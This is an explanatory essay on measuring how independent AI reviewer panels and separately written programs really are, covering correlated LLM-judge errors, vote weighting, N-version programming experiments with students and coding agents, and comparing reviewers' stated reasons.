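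In this model, a single dissent proves that the reviewers judged independently, so eight "sound" verdicts and one "flawed" would give odds of 4⁷, or 16,384 to 1, in favor of "sound". In practice, reviewers can share an error without all agreeing, because a misleading passage may sway most of them and miss one. Trusting an 8 to 1 split more than a unanimous vote is justified only after checking how the panel has done on items with known answers.

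### Nine models on four tests

Kohli's nine models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, came from seven families. The sentence-pair test from the previous section is called MNLI. Kohli also used SNLI, which is the same task with other sentences, and AlphaNLI, in which models choose which of two explanations fits a story better. Each of these three tests had 1,000 items, and the answer key was the most common of 100 human labels for each item. In a fourth test, RewardBench, models choose the better of two AI answers, and the test has its own answer key.

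| Test | Effective votes | Panel majority right | Best single model right | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions come from the simulation in the previous section, which already allows for some shared difficulty. On three of the four tests, the best single model clearly beat the panel, but an organiser needs an answer key to identify that model. On MNLI, the nine models averaged 67.5%, so a model picked at random would usually have done worse than the panel.

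Other panels also tend to do worse than their best member. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible panel of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. A majority vote beat the best member in 9.95% of panels on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions and 0.61% on questions that require combining several documents. In every panel, another member was right on at least one item that the best member got wrong, but the vote seldom made use of this.

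Kim's arithmetic shows why. A majority of three is wrong when at least two members are. Adding up the joint errors of the three pairs counts an item once if exactly two members miss it and three times if all three do. The majority's error rate is therefore 3D − 2F, where D is the average share of items that both members of a pair miss and F is the share that all three miss. If D is 11% and F is 8%, the majority is wrong on 17% of items. That is better than any one member if each is wrong on 20%, but worse than a single reviewer who is wrong on 15%.

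All nine of Kohli's models gave the same MNLI label on 319 items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the models had been independent, it would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Unanimous labels were still the panel's most reliable. When eight models agreed and one dissented, the majority was right on only 79% of items, so this panel did not behave like the all-or-nothing model above.

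Using different companies' models barely helped. The average φ was 0.436 for pairs from the same family and 0.389 for pairs from different families. Only two pairs shared a family, so the size of this gap is uncertain, but the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each family, the panel fell to 1.93 effective votes. Cutting the panel from nine reviewers to seven would by itself have reduced it only to about 2.09, so the best models were somewhat more correlated than the rest.

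Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering raised φ from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. That is possible, but the experiment didn't examine the reasoning and used only one task. Organisers should at least not assume that asking members for reasons makes a panel more independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers all left the panel worth 2.15 to 2.18 independent votes.

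### When the human majority may not be the truth

Some of the shared errors that Kohli counts may not be errors, because the items were chosen to include many on which people disagree. Across the three human-labelled tests, 28 items had an exact tie for the most popular label. In one case, two labels had 49 votes each and the third had 2. The order in which a program had stored the votes settled these ties. The ties themselves matter little, since settling all 28 the other way changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

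Close votes are a larger concern. On the 51 MNLI items that every model got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. If a sentence has two reasonable readings and all the models prefer the less popular one, their shared preference is arguably not a mistake. Kohli also calculated the effective number of votes for the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, and it was 2.67. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the correlation, but even on clear items the panel was worth far fewer than nine independent votes.

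*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the three human-labelled tests with 32 models. When each answer was marked right or wrong against the most popular human label, the 32 models were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes. The paper then compared the panel's mix of labels with the human mix, without assuming one right answer.

Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels, and the panel splits 90%, 10% and 0%. The panel's squared error is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.14. The expected squared error from the labels of m randomly drawn people would be (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²)/m, or 0.54/m. The two are equal when m is 0.54/0.14, so the panel is worth about 3.9 people. With errors averaged over all the items, the 32 models were worth 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.7 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Li and colleagues estimate that adding similar models without limit would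 raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. In peer review, eight models were worth a similar number, 2.4 to 3.0 people.

A third count, based on how varied the models' departures from the human mix were, came to between 4.2 and 6.5 people. It is higher because departures can be varied and still large, leaving the average far from the human mix. The same votes can support a claim of two opinions or of six, so a report should state which count it used. The right-or-wrong count is usually the relevant one for scientific review, where a proof either has a gap or doesn't, but matching the spread of human opinion makes more sense for judging whether a paper is interesting.

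### A panel that beat every member

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel with a similar effective number of votes that did much better. Amazon researchers gave seven models three prompts each, making 21 reviewers, and asked them to check descriptions of 12,726 products. Each reviewer decided whether the text supported a stated fact, contradicted it or left it unknown. For example, if a laptop stand is advertised with a "Silver Finish", the text supports the colour silver, contradicts black and leaves a weight of 1.2 kg unknown.

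The average φ was 0.36, so the 21 reviewers were worth 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 independent votes. Their majority was right on about 95% of products, compared with 92.1% for the best single reviewer and 88.0% for the average one. A panel can therefore be useful even if its effective number of votes is low. A majority could evidently correct many of the errors that the reviewers didn't share.

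However, the answer key favoured the panel. The researchers had generated each description to fit an intended label, and they accepted that label without human review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it. This happened for 89% of products, and an expert decided the rest. If the majority and the intended label agreed but were wrong, the panel was marked right and a reviewer who had correctly dissented was marked wrong.

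An expert rechecked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. Weighted to the whole dataset, that rate suggests that about 2% of all products had a wrong label that matched the panel's verdict, so the panel's accuracy would be nearer 93%. The best single reviewer's score would also fall if it had made the same mistakes, or rise if it had disagreed with the panel on those products, so the panel's three-point lead is uncertain.

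The check was more reassuring about unanimous verdicts, since the expert overturned none of the 100 in the sample. That is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, but not with the 9.1% that Kohli found. However, product facts are less ambiguous than Kohli's sentence pairs, and every verdict in the sample also matched the intended label, which is extra evidence that an ordinary panel doesn't have.

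Using different models made reviewers more independent than using different prompts did. Reviewers built on the same model had an average φ of 0.53, against 0.34 for reviewers built on different models. Panels of three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for panels of one model with three prompts. An organiser with a budget for three reviews should probably use three different models.

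### How often independent reviewers should disagree

Independent reviewers who sometimes err will often disagree, though users may take this as a sign that the panel has failed. Nine independent reviewers who are each 80% accurate are unanimous on only 13% of items. They have one dissenter on 30% and at least two on 56%. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each 90% accurate will split with at least two on each side 61% of the time, even though their majority is almost never wrong.

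If a panel disagrees much less than this, something other than independent judgment must explain it. Sasahara and colleagues call the shortfall a "dissent deficit". To measure it, an organiser estimates the reviewers' accuracy on items with known answers, calculates how often independent reviewers of that accuracy would split, and compares this with how often the panel actually splits. For K reviewers who are right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of at least two votes on each side is

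1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p).

The nine models on Kohli's MNLI panel disagreed much less often than independent models would. They were all right on 29% of items, whereas nine independent models with the same average accuracy would all be right on about 3% if every item were equally hard.

Variation in question difficulty can account for part of such a gap. In one of Sasahara and colleagues' examples, 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time on every question, and they split on 95% of questions. If the advisers are right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% on the other half, their average accuracy is still 70%, but they split on only 73% of questions. A moderate correlation of 0.2 in the advisers' underlying tendency to err had a smaller effect in the simulations, lowering the split rate to 82.5%. An organiser who ignores difficulty could therefore wrongly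 conclude that an independent panel shares errors.

A normal amount of dissent doesn't establish independence either, because some kinds of dependence increase dissent. Suppose four advisers are all correct on 50% of questions, split two to two on 40%, and are all wrong on 10%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.37, yet they split evenly more often than independent advisers of the same accuracy, who would do so on 26% of questions. A split rate above or below the one expected from independent advisers needs an explanation.

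### Does weighting the votes help?

An organiser can give more weight to accurate reviewers, or less to reviewers whose errors overlap. Kohli tried both. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, did the same with three judges that marked other models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, used six judges to decide whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is accurate.

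| Study and task | Equal votes | Weighted by accuracy | Adjusted for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| Kohli, SNLI | 77.7% | 77.7% | 78.4% |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 88.7% | 86.2% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 94.1% |
| Kuai and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | 84.7% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues, relevance | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues, toxicity | 69% | 72% | 79% |
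| Balasubramanian and colleagues, summaries | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Weighting votes by accuracy can help when some reviewers are much better than others. Accuracy weights produced nearly all of the improvement Kuai and colleagues found with a panel that included GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Kohli's models had MNLI error rates between 28% and 36%, so the weights were nearly equal and changed few verdicts. Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each reviewer's error rates without an answer key. It did worse than equal votes on MNLI and slightly better on AlphaNLI.

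Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel worth about two. But the effective number of votes describes a simple average, and the pattern of votes may contain information that an average discards. Balasubramanian and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which every judge is right only half the time, so neither majority voting nor weighting judges by accuracy can do better than guessing. The judges tend to vote together when the true answer is "yes" and to split when it is "no", so a rule based only on how strongly they agree can find the answer almost every time if there are enough judges.

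Their method learns such patterns by fitting a term for each pair of judges, and it gained 7 to 8 points over accuracy weights on all three tasks. Kohli's adjustment was simpler and less stable, and it lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. The amount of data may also have contributed to the difference, since Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted 15 pairs of judges on up to 3,000 items, whereas Kohli estimated 36 correlations from 800 items at a time. *CARE* (2026) models influences the judges share, such as the length and style of an answer, and also reports better results than majority voting or averaging.

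An organiser can also change the panel's membership. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced up to two. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the models' departures from human opinion 25% to 56% more varied. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and those they added ranked between 15th and 32nd. A weaker reviewer can evidently be more useful than a strong one that repeats the others' mistakes. But the search compared thousands of possible panels on the same items, so some of the small gains in accuracy may be luck. An organiser should confirm them on new items before relying on the revised panel.

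## A complete test: programs written separately to one specification

Computer programs allow a fuller test of independence than papers or factual claims do. An experimenter can give one specification to many programmers, run all their programs on a million inputs, and count how often two or more fail on the same input. The count matters to engineers who combine the outputs of separately written programs by vote, a practice called N-version programming.

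### Twenty-seven programs for one missile-defence task

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to the same specification (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). Each program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions (such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile.

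The students could not discuss the project with one another, but they could consult any reference book. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them and hidden some of the dependence.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 values in each output with those of a trusted "gold" program. Any difference counted as a failure. No more than eight programs disagreed with the gold program on any one input, whereas nearly all 27 would have if it alone had been wrong.

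The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Yet 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail.

### Compare observed and expected joint failures

Independent programs also fail together occasionally, so Knight and Leveson calculated how often this should happen. Their method works for any number of programs, N, and any number of inputs, n:

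1. Estimate each program's failure rate, pᵢ, by dividing its failures by n.
2. Multiply the success rates to get the probability that no program fails on an input: P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).
3. Find the probability that exactly one program fails. For program i, this is pᵢ times the probability that all the others succeed, or P₀pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). The sum over all the programs is P₁.
4. Subtract to get the probability that two or more fail: P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁.
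5. Compare the observed number of joint failures, K, with the expected number, nP_more:

z = (K − nP_more) / √(nP_more(1 − P_more)).

The denominator is the standard deviation that K would have if failures were independent. If z is above 2.33, we can reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

The same formula works for a panel. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong on 20% of 1,000 items. Then P₀ is 0.512, P₁ is 0.384 and P_more is 0.104, so at least two should be wrong on about 104 items. If at least two are wrong on 170, z is 66/9.65, or 6.8.

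*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) puts the expected number of joint failures among the 27 programs at 127. The observed number was 1,255, almost ten times as many, which gives a z-score of 100.51. Like Bradley's figures for matching wrong answers, the z-score shows that chance can't explain the excess, but it doesn't measure how strong the dependence is.

Distance between the programmers did not prevent shared failures. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson were answering critics who blamed the result on casual programming methods. By then, a group led by NASA had reached the same conclusion using programs developed by a method much closer to the one the critics recommended.

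### AI coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They ran 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of these 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests.

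On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.2).

One very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, makes this excess look smaller than it is. Pairs that include it account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Without it, we would expect about 30, but the other programs would still fail together on at least 419 inputs.

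Most of the joint failures seem to come from a single mistake. There were 419 joint failures among the Pascal programs, and the same number among the Python programs and among the Rust programs. Since there were only 429 altogether, these must be almost entirely the same inputs. Ron and colleagues found that many programs mishandled the two conditions that ask whether three spaced-out points fit inside a circle of a given radius. These programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake gives the wrong answer.

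Using a different language or agent gave little protection against shared failures. Ron and colleagues could calculate φ for 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

### Voting helped anyway

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 programs and took a majority vote in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a trio. Of the trios, 11,844 (68%) had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs.

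*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) made the same calculation for the students' programs. The last row of the table follows from the expected joint failures.

| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failures expected | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Mean failures, one program | 698 | 387 |
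| Mean failures, majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Mean failures, majority of three, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

Voting reduced failures 19-fold for the students but only threefold for the agents, even though the students' programs had the larger excess of joint failures. This is probably because each mistake was shared by fewer of the students' programs. Bishop (1995) reports in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that no fault appeared in more than four of the 27 student programs. If 18 of the agents' 48 programs had the circle mistake, 5,406 trios would contain at least two of them and fail, which is close to the 5,452 that did fail.

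On that estimate, a program chosen at random has the circle mistake 37.5% of the time, and at least two of three programs chosen at random have it 31.3% of the time. Voting therefore removed only about a sixth of the failures from this mistake, but nearly all of those from other mistakes.

A panel that fails the independence test can still be useful for the same reason. A second and third reviewer protect well against one reviewer's careless slip, but poorly against a misconception that many models share. The size of the benefit is hard to predict. In NASA's data, Littlewood and colleagues found that voting reduced failures by a factor of between 2 and 64, depending on the operating conditions. The benefit tended to shrink as the programs became more reliable, whereas in the students' data it tended to grow. An organiser who upgrades the reviewers should therefore measure the benefit again.

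Besides majority voting, programs can be combined in pairs that fail only when both programs fail. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) found that pairing programs written by language models in this way can improve reliability, though the gain depended on the specification, the programming language and how the models generated the code. An organiser can use reviewers similarly by investigating a paper whenever either of two reviewers reports a flaw. A flaw then goes unnoticed only if both reviewers miss it, but the organiser has to deal with false alarms from both.

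### How much of the possible gain voting realises

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether these results hold for more than one task. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then measured how much voting improved the rest:

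share of the gain realised = (accuracy of the vote − average accuracy of the members) / (accuracy expected if independent − average accuracy of the members).

For example, if three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right 89.6% of the time, 9.6 points more than a single reviewer. If the actual majority is right 84% of the time, the panel has gained 4 of those 9.6 points, or 42%.

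Nogueira and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Single programs were correct 88% of the time, majority votes of three programs 90%, and majority votes of five 91%. Voting achieved 43% of the possible gain with three programs and 44% with five. When one model wrote all the programs, these figures fell to 27% and 24%. Using several languages or prompts made much less difference than using several models.

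By the same measure, Kohli's nine reviewers did worse, realising only 17% of the possible gain on the MNLI test.

A panel can achieve a high share of the gain and still be less accurate than its best member, because the measure compares the vote with the average member. The most accurate pairing of models in the study, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. The calculation also assumes that every test is equally hard, so the differences in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described may explain some of the missing gain.

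### Test each pair of programs

Knight and Leveson's statistic covers a whole group, so it doesn't identify which members fail together. Nogueira and colleagues used a pairwise test. Suppose one program fails Fᵢ of T tests and another fails Fⱼ. If the failures fall on tests at random, the expected number of shared failures is

E = FᵢFⱼ/T.

The test compares this with the observed number, O:

Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = FᵢFⱼ(T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1)).

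V is the variance of the overlap between two random sets of these sizes. If one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, E is 2 and V is 0.67. If the second program fails all four tests that the first fails, Z is 2/0.82, or 2.4. Like φ, Z adjusts for how often each program fails.

The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the average was 3.39. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more alike on difficult inputs, but much of the increase probably comes from using more tests. Z equals φ multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, and each problem had ten ordinary tests but about 21 edge cases. If φ stayed the same, the extra tests alone would raise the average from 2.04 to roughly 3. An organiser should therefore report φ beside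 Z when comparing tests of different sizes.

### Different failures can have the same cause

Programs can look different and still share mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues measured how similar the code was on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity averaged 0.76 between C++ programs from the same model and 0.55 between those from different models. Programs from different models still failed on the same tests much more often than they would by chance. Differences in wording, length and structure between a panel's reviews are similarly weak evidence of independence.

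Different patterns of failure can also come from the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 partly correct programs for a problem about which values on a grid are connected, and found 16 patterns of failure. Most arose because the programs relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Two of the students' programs had the same error in checking whether three points lie on a line. It caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in the other, because the rest of the code differed. All 37 were among the 231, yet φ for these failures is only 0.40.

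Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found apparently different logical errors that caused programs to fail on the same inputs. Bishop describes error masking as one way this can happen. Many of the missile program's conditions hold if at least one set of radar points meets them, so a mistake about one set has no effect when another set meets the condition.

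Suppose two programs have unrelated faults, each of which produces a wrong intermediate value on 1% of inputs, and other values hide both faults on the same 90% of inputs. Each program then visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs, and both fail together on 0.001%, which is ten times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Bishop suggests the missile task may be close to a worst case for this effect.

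Overall verdicts on papers can hide errors in the same way. If a paper has one obvious flaw and one subtle flaw, a reviewer who misses the subtle one still correctly answers "flawed". The miss affects the verdict only when the paper has no other flaw. Two reviewers with unrelated blind spots may therefore give wrong verdicts on many of the same papers. To reduce this effect, an organiser can also score each known flaw separately.

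### An ambiguous question is a common cause

Reviewers who interpret an unclear instruction the same way can make the same mistake even if they have no other connection. Bishop reports that the specification was the main source of common faults in several early programming experiments. In a German experiment on reactor protection, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In another project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program, and every fault that remained came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults appeared in only one program and two appeared in two programs, so ambiguity can cause disagreement as well as shared error.

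Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity caused their programs' common faults, because they had rewritten the specification after an earlier project exposed its problems. Ron and colleagues trace most of the agents' failures to hard or ambiguous parts of that specification. The circle conditions, which caused most of the joint failures, were hard but not really ambiguous. The programs had to check whether the points could fit within or on a circle of a given radius, and they used the wrong geometry.

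Two other conditions, which compare an angle with a limit, were ambiguous because the specification's glossary lets programmers measure the angle in either direction. The direction makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to compare numbers to six significant digits. For example, if an angle must be below 0.001, an angle of 0.000999 meets the condition. Measured in the other direction, the same angle is 6.282186 and must be above 6.282185. These two numbers are equal to six digits, so the condition isn't met. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used one direction and the reference program used the other, so the experiment counted failures where the programs had followed the glossary.

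Reviewers who are asked whether a paper contains "a serious error" must make a similar choice. If the prompt doesn't specify whether an exaggerated claim in the abstract counts, three reviewers may all assume that it doesn't and call the paper sound. An organiser who meant to include such claims would record three matching errors, although the reviewers may have read the paper as carefully as the organiser did and disagree only about what counts as a serious error.

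Clearer instructions can prevent some of these errors. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people write programs with ChatGPT. One task was to suggest meeting times within "typical working hours", but the instructions didn't state the hours. A simple template for goals, inputs and outputs reduced failures on hidden tests by only 8.7%. Also requiring participants to specify details such as edge cases, forbidden behaviour and rules for breaking ties reduced failures by 47.2%. The experiment didn't measure whether separately written programs failed on the same inputs, but programs based on fewer wrong guesses should share fewer errors.

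Too much instruction can make reviewers more alike. In their reply, Knight and Leveson criticise a rival experiment whose 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, leaving programmers little room to differ. An organiser should therefore define what counts as an error but let each reviewer decide how to look for it.

### What doesn't carry over to reviewers

These experiments depended on a reference program that could determine the correct answer in a million cases. No program can decide whether a paper's conclusion is important or its evidence strong enough. An organiser can still calculate z from human verdicts, but, as in the study of conference papers, disagreeing with those verdicts isn't necessarily an error.

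An organiser also can't test reviewers on as many inputs as the programs received. An average student program failed about once in 1,400 inputs, and a million inputs were enough to study such rare failures. With 100 papers, an organiser can detect only common failures. A finished program normally gives the same output for the same input, but a reviewer may change its verdict between runs. These random changes lower φ, so two inconsistent reviewers can appear less dependent than they are.

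Voting is also harder with reviews. A program can compare 241 true-or-false values exactly, but someone has to decide whether "the sample is too small" and "the study lacks statistical power" are the same criticism. If one reviewer rejects a paper for its statistics and another for its citations, the paper gets two votes for rejection even though neither reviewer has confirmed the other's objection.

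Some parts of a review can still be tested in nearly the same way as the programs. If three reviewers separately recalculate a regression from a paper's data, the organiser can check their answers against a correct analysis, repeat this on many datasets and count how often more than one reviewer gets the same dataset wrong. The result would apply to their statistical checking but would not show whether they judge a paper's importance independently.

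## Compare the reasons behind a shared conclusion

Two reviewers can reject the same paper while contradicting each other about what is wrong with it. Suppose a paper is sound only if its data are good and its inference from them is valid, and three reviewers judge both points:

| Reviewer | Are the data good? | Is the inference valid? | Is the paper sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
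| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three reviewers, A and B, reject the paper, even though a majority accepts the data and a majority accepts the inference. A trusts the data but rejects the inference, and B does the reverse, so each disagrees with the other's reason for rejecting the paper.

Looking at the reasons can reverse the conclusion. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time on each point, all the judgments are independent, and each point had an even chance of being good beforehand, so the paper had a 25% chance of being sound. Someone who sees only the three verdicts should put that chance at 24%. But A and B disagree on each point, so their judgments cancel out, leaving C's "yes". The data are then 80% likely to be good and the inference 80% likely to be valid, so someone who sees the reasons should put the chance that the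 paper is sound at 64%. Without C, it would still be 25%, so the agreement between A and B on the verdict is no evidence about whether the paper is sound.

### The doctrinal paradox

Legal scholars found this problem in courts with several judges. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) call it the doctrinal paradox, which arises when "reasons and outcomes pull apart". *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. If the judges split as A, B and C did, a vote on liability clears the defendant, but separate votes on the two premises make the defendant liable.

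Even a unanimous verdict can conflict with the majority's view of every premise. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each thinks that only one of three necessary conditions fails, but they each pick a different one. All three therefore vote against the measure, although a two-to-one majority thinks each condition is met. An AI panel could do the same if one reviewer faulted only a paper's data, another only its analysis and the third only its citations. With the same 80% accuracy and even starting odds on each point, the paper would have a 51% chance of being sound even though all three reviewers called it flawed.

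Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions*, asked whether a group finds the truth more often by voting on the premises or on the conclusion. Voting on the premises is always better if the group has to be right for the right reasons. The formulas in their *Democracy and Argument* give the size of the advantage. If three reviewers are each 80% accurate on each of two premises, majority votes on the premises get both right 80% of the time (0.896²). A single reviewer gets both right 64% of the time, and the chance that at least two of the three do is only 70%.

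If any correct verdict counts, whatever the reasons behind it, the advantage of voting on the premises is smaller and can disappear. When each premise holds in half of all papers, voting on the premises gives the correct verdict 90.1% of the time and voting on the conclusion 89.1%. When each premise holds in only a fifth of papers, the figures are 95.5% and 96.3%. Voting on the conclusion does better here because a reviewer can misjudge a premise and still correctly reject the paper. If only the inference is bad, for example, a reviewer who wrongly rejects the data will answer "flawed" whatever they think of the inference. On such papers, a reviewer gives the right verdict 84% of the time but judges both premises correctly only 64% of the time, so about a quarter of the correct rejections include a mistake about the reasons.

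The organiser should ask for a judgment on every point, even from a reviewer who has already found a fatal flaw. If a reviewer criticises the data and doesn't mention the inference, the organiser can't tell whether the reviewer accepted the inference or never checked it.

Some disagreement about reasons is harmless. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how people in legal disputes often agree on an outcome and a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Two reviewers might agree that a trial of 40 patients is too small to support its claim, even though they follow rival schools of statistics. Reviewers A and B don't share even a narrow explanation. Sunstein values these agreements as a source of social stability and mutual respect. Those benefits may justify a court in accepting such an agreement, but they don't make its outcome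 more likely to be correct.

### What the same, different and conflicting reasons support

Two reviewers who give the same sound reason may well have worked separately, since competent reviewers tend to find the same proof or the same sign error. Suppose a fraction f of reviewers working separately would give a particular reason for their verdict. Two independent reviewers both give it with probability f², but if the second copies the first, both give it with probability f. The match is therefore 1/f times as likely under copying as under independence. That ratio is only 1.25 for a reason that 80% of reviewers would give, but 100 for a mistake that 1% would make.

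An identical mistake is much stronger evidence of a common source if nothing in the item prompts it. If a paper's abstract misprints the number of patients, many reviewers will repeat the error and f is high. But if the paper gives the number correctly and two reviews contain the same wrong figure, f is tiny, though the match still doesn't identify the source. As with item difficulty, estimating f only from similar models can hide a misconception they share.

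Different but compatible reasons can make a rejection more convincing, because one valid objection is enough to reject a paper. If two objections each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of each other, there is a 91% chance that at least one is right. But approval requires every part of the paper to be sound. If one reviewer checked only the data and another only the inference, their two "sound" verdicts amount to one check of the whole paper.

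When two reviewers' reasons conflict, at least one reviewer is wrong about something, and their shared verdict may be worth no more than the agreement between A and B. The conflict is some evidence that neither copied the other's argument, but one could have copied the verdict and invented a justification, since the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determined its answer.

Two reviews can also make the same argument in different words. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems. Two solutions counted as different approaches if they differed meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem or in the viewpoint they took, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Standard measures of text similarity often got this wrong. Small changes, such as rewriting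 y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, could make two versions of one approach score as less similar than two different approaches.

Two solutions share much of their text even when their approaches differ, because both restate the problem and format the answer. Lee and colleagues also found that training a model to vary its text doesn't necessarily make it vary its approach. Sixteen correct solutions from Qwen2.5-7B contained about 2.0 distinct approaches on average. After training with three methods meant to preserve diversity, the average fell to between 1.5 and 1.6.

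### How to code the reasons

The organiser can compare reasons by breaking the reviews into parts and having people classify them, which social scientists call coding.

1. Start with the isolated first-round reviews, and ask for reasons in the same format that the panel will use in practice. (Written reasoning raised the error correlation among Kohli's nine models, so the format may matter.)
2. Break each review into single claims and inferences, such as "the trial had 40 patients" and "so it could not detect an effect this small".
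3. Remove the verdicts and the models' names, and shuffle the claims from different reviews together.
4. Match claims that mean the same thing. A good test is whether each claim implies the other.
5. Put each review's steps back in order, still without the verdict, and mark which steps the verdict needs. A step is needed if the remaining steps would no longer support the conclusion without it.
6. Check the needed steps against the paper and mark the mistaken ones.
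7. Have two people code the same sample separately, and calculate their agreement before they discuss any differences.
8. Code several runs of a single model in the same way, to find out how much the stated reasons vary without any change of reviewer.

Step 3 shuffles the claims as well as deleting the verdict, because a coder may still be able to infer the verdict from the remaining text. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people could infer the verdict from 87% of the explanations that AI judges had written for wrong verdicts. A coder who knows that two reviews reached the same verdict may be too ready to see the same argument in both.

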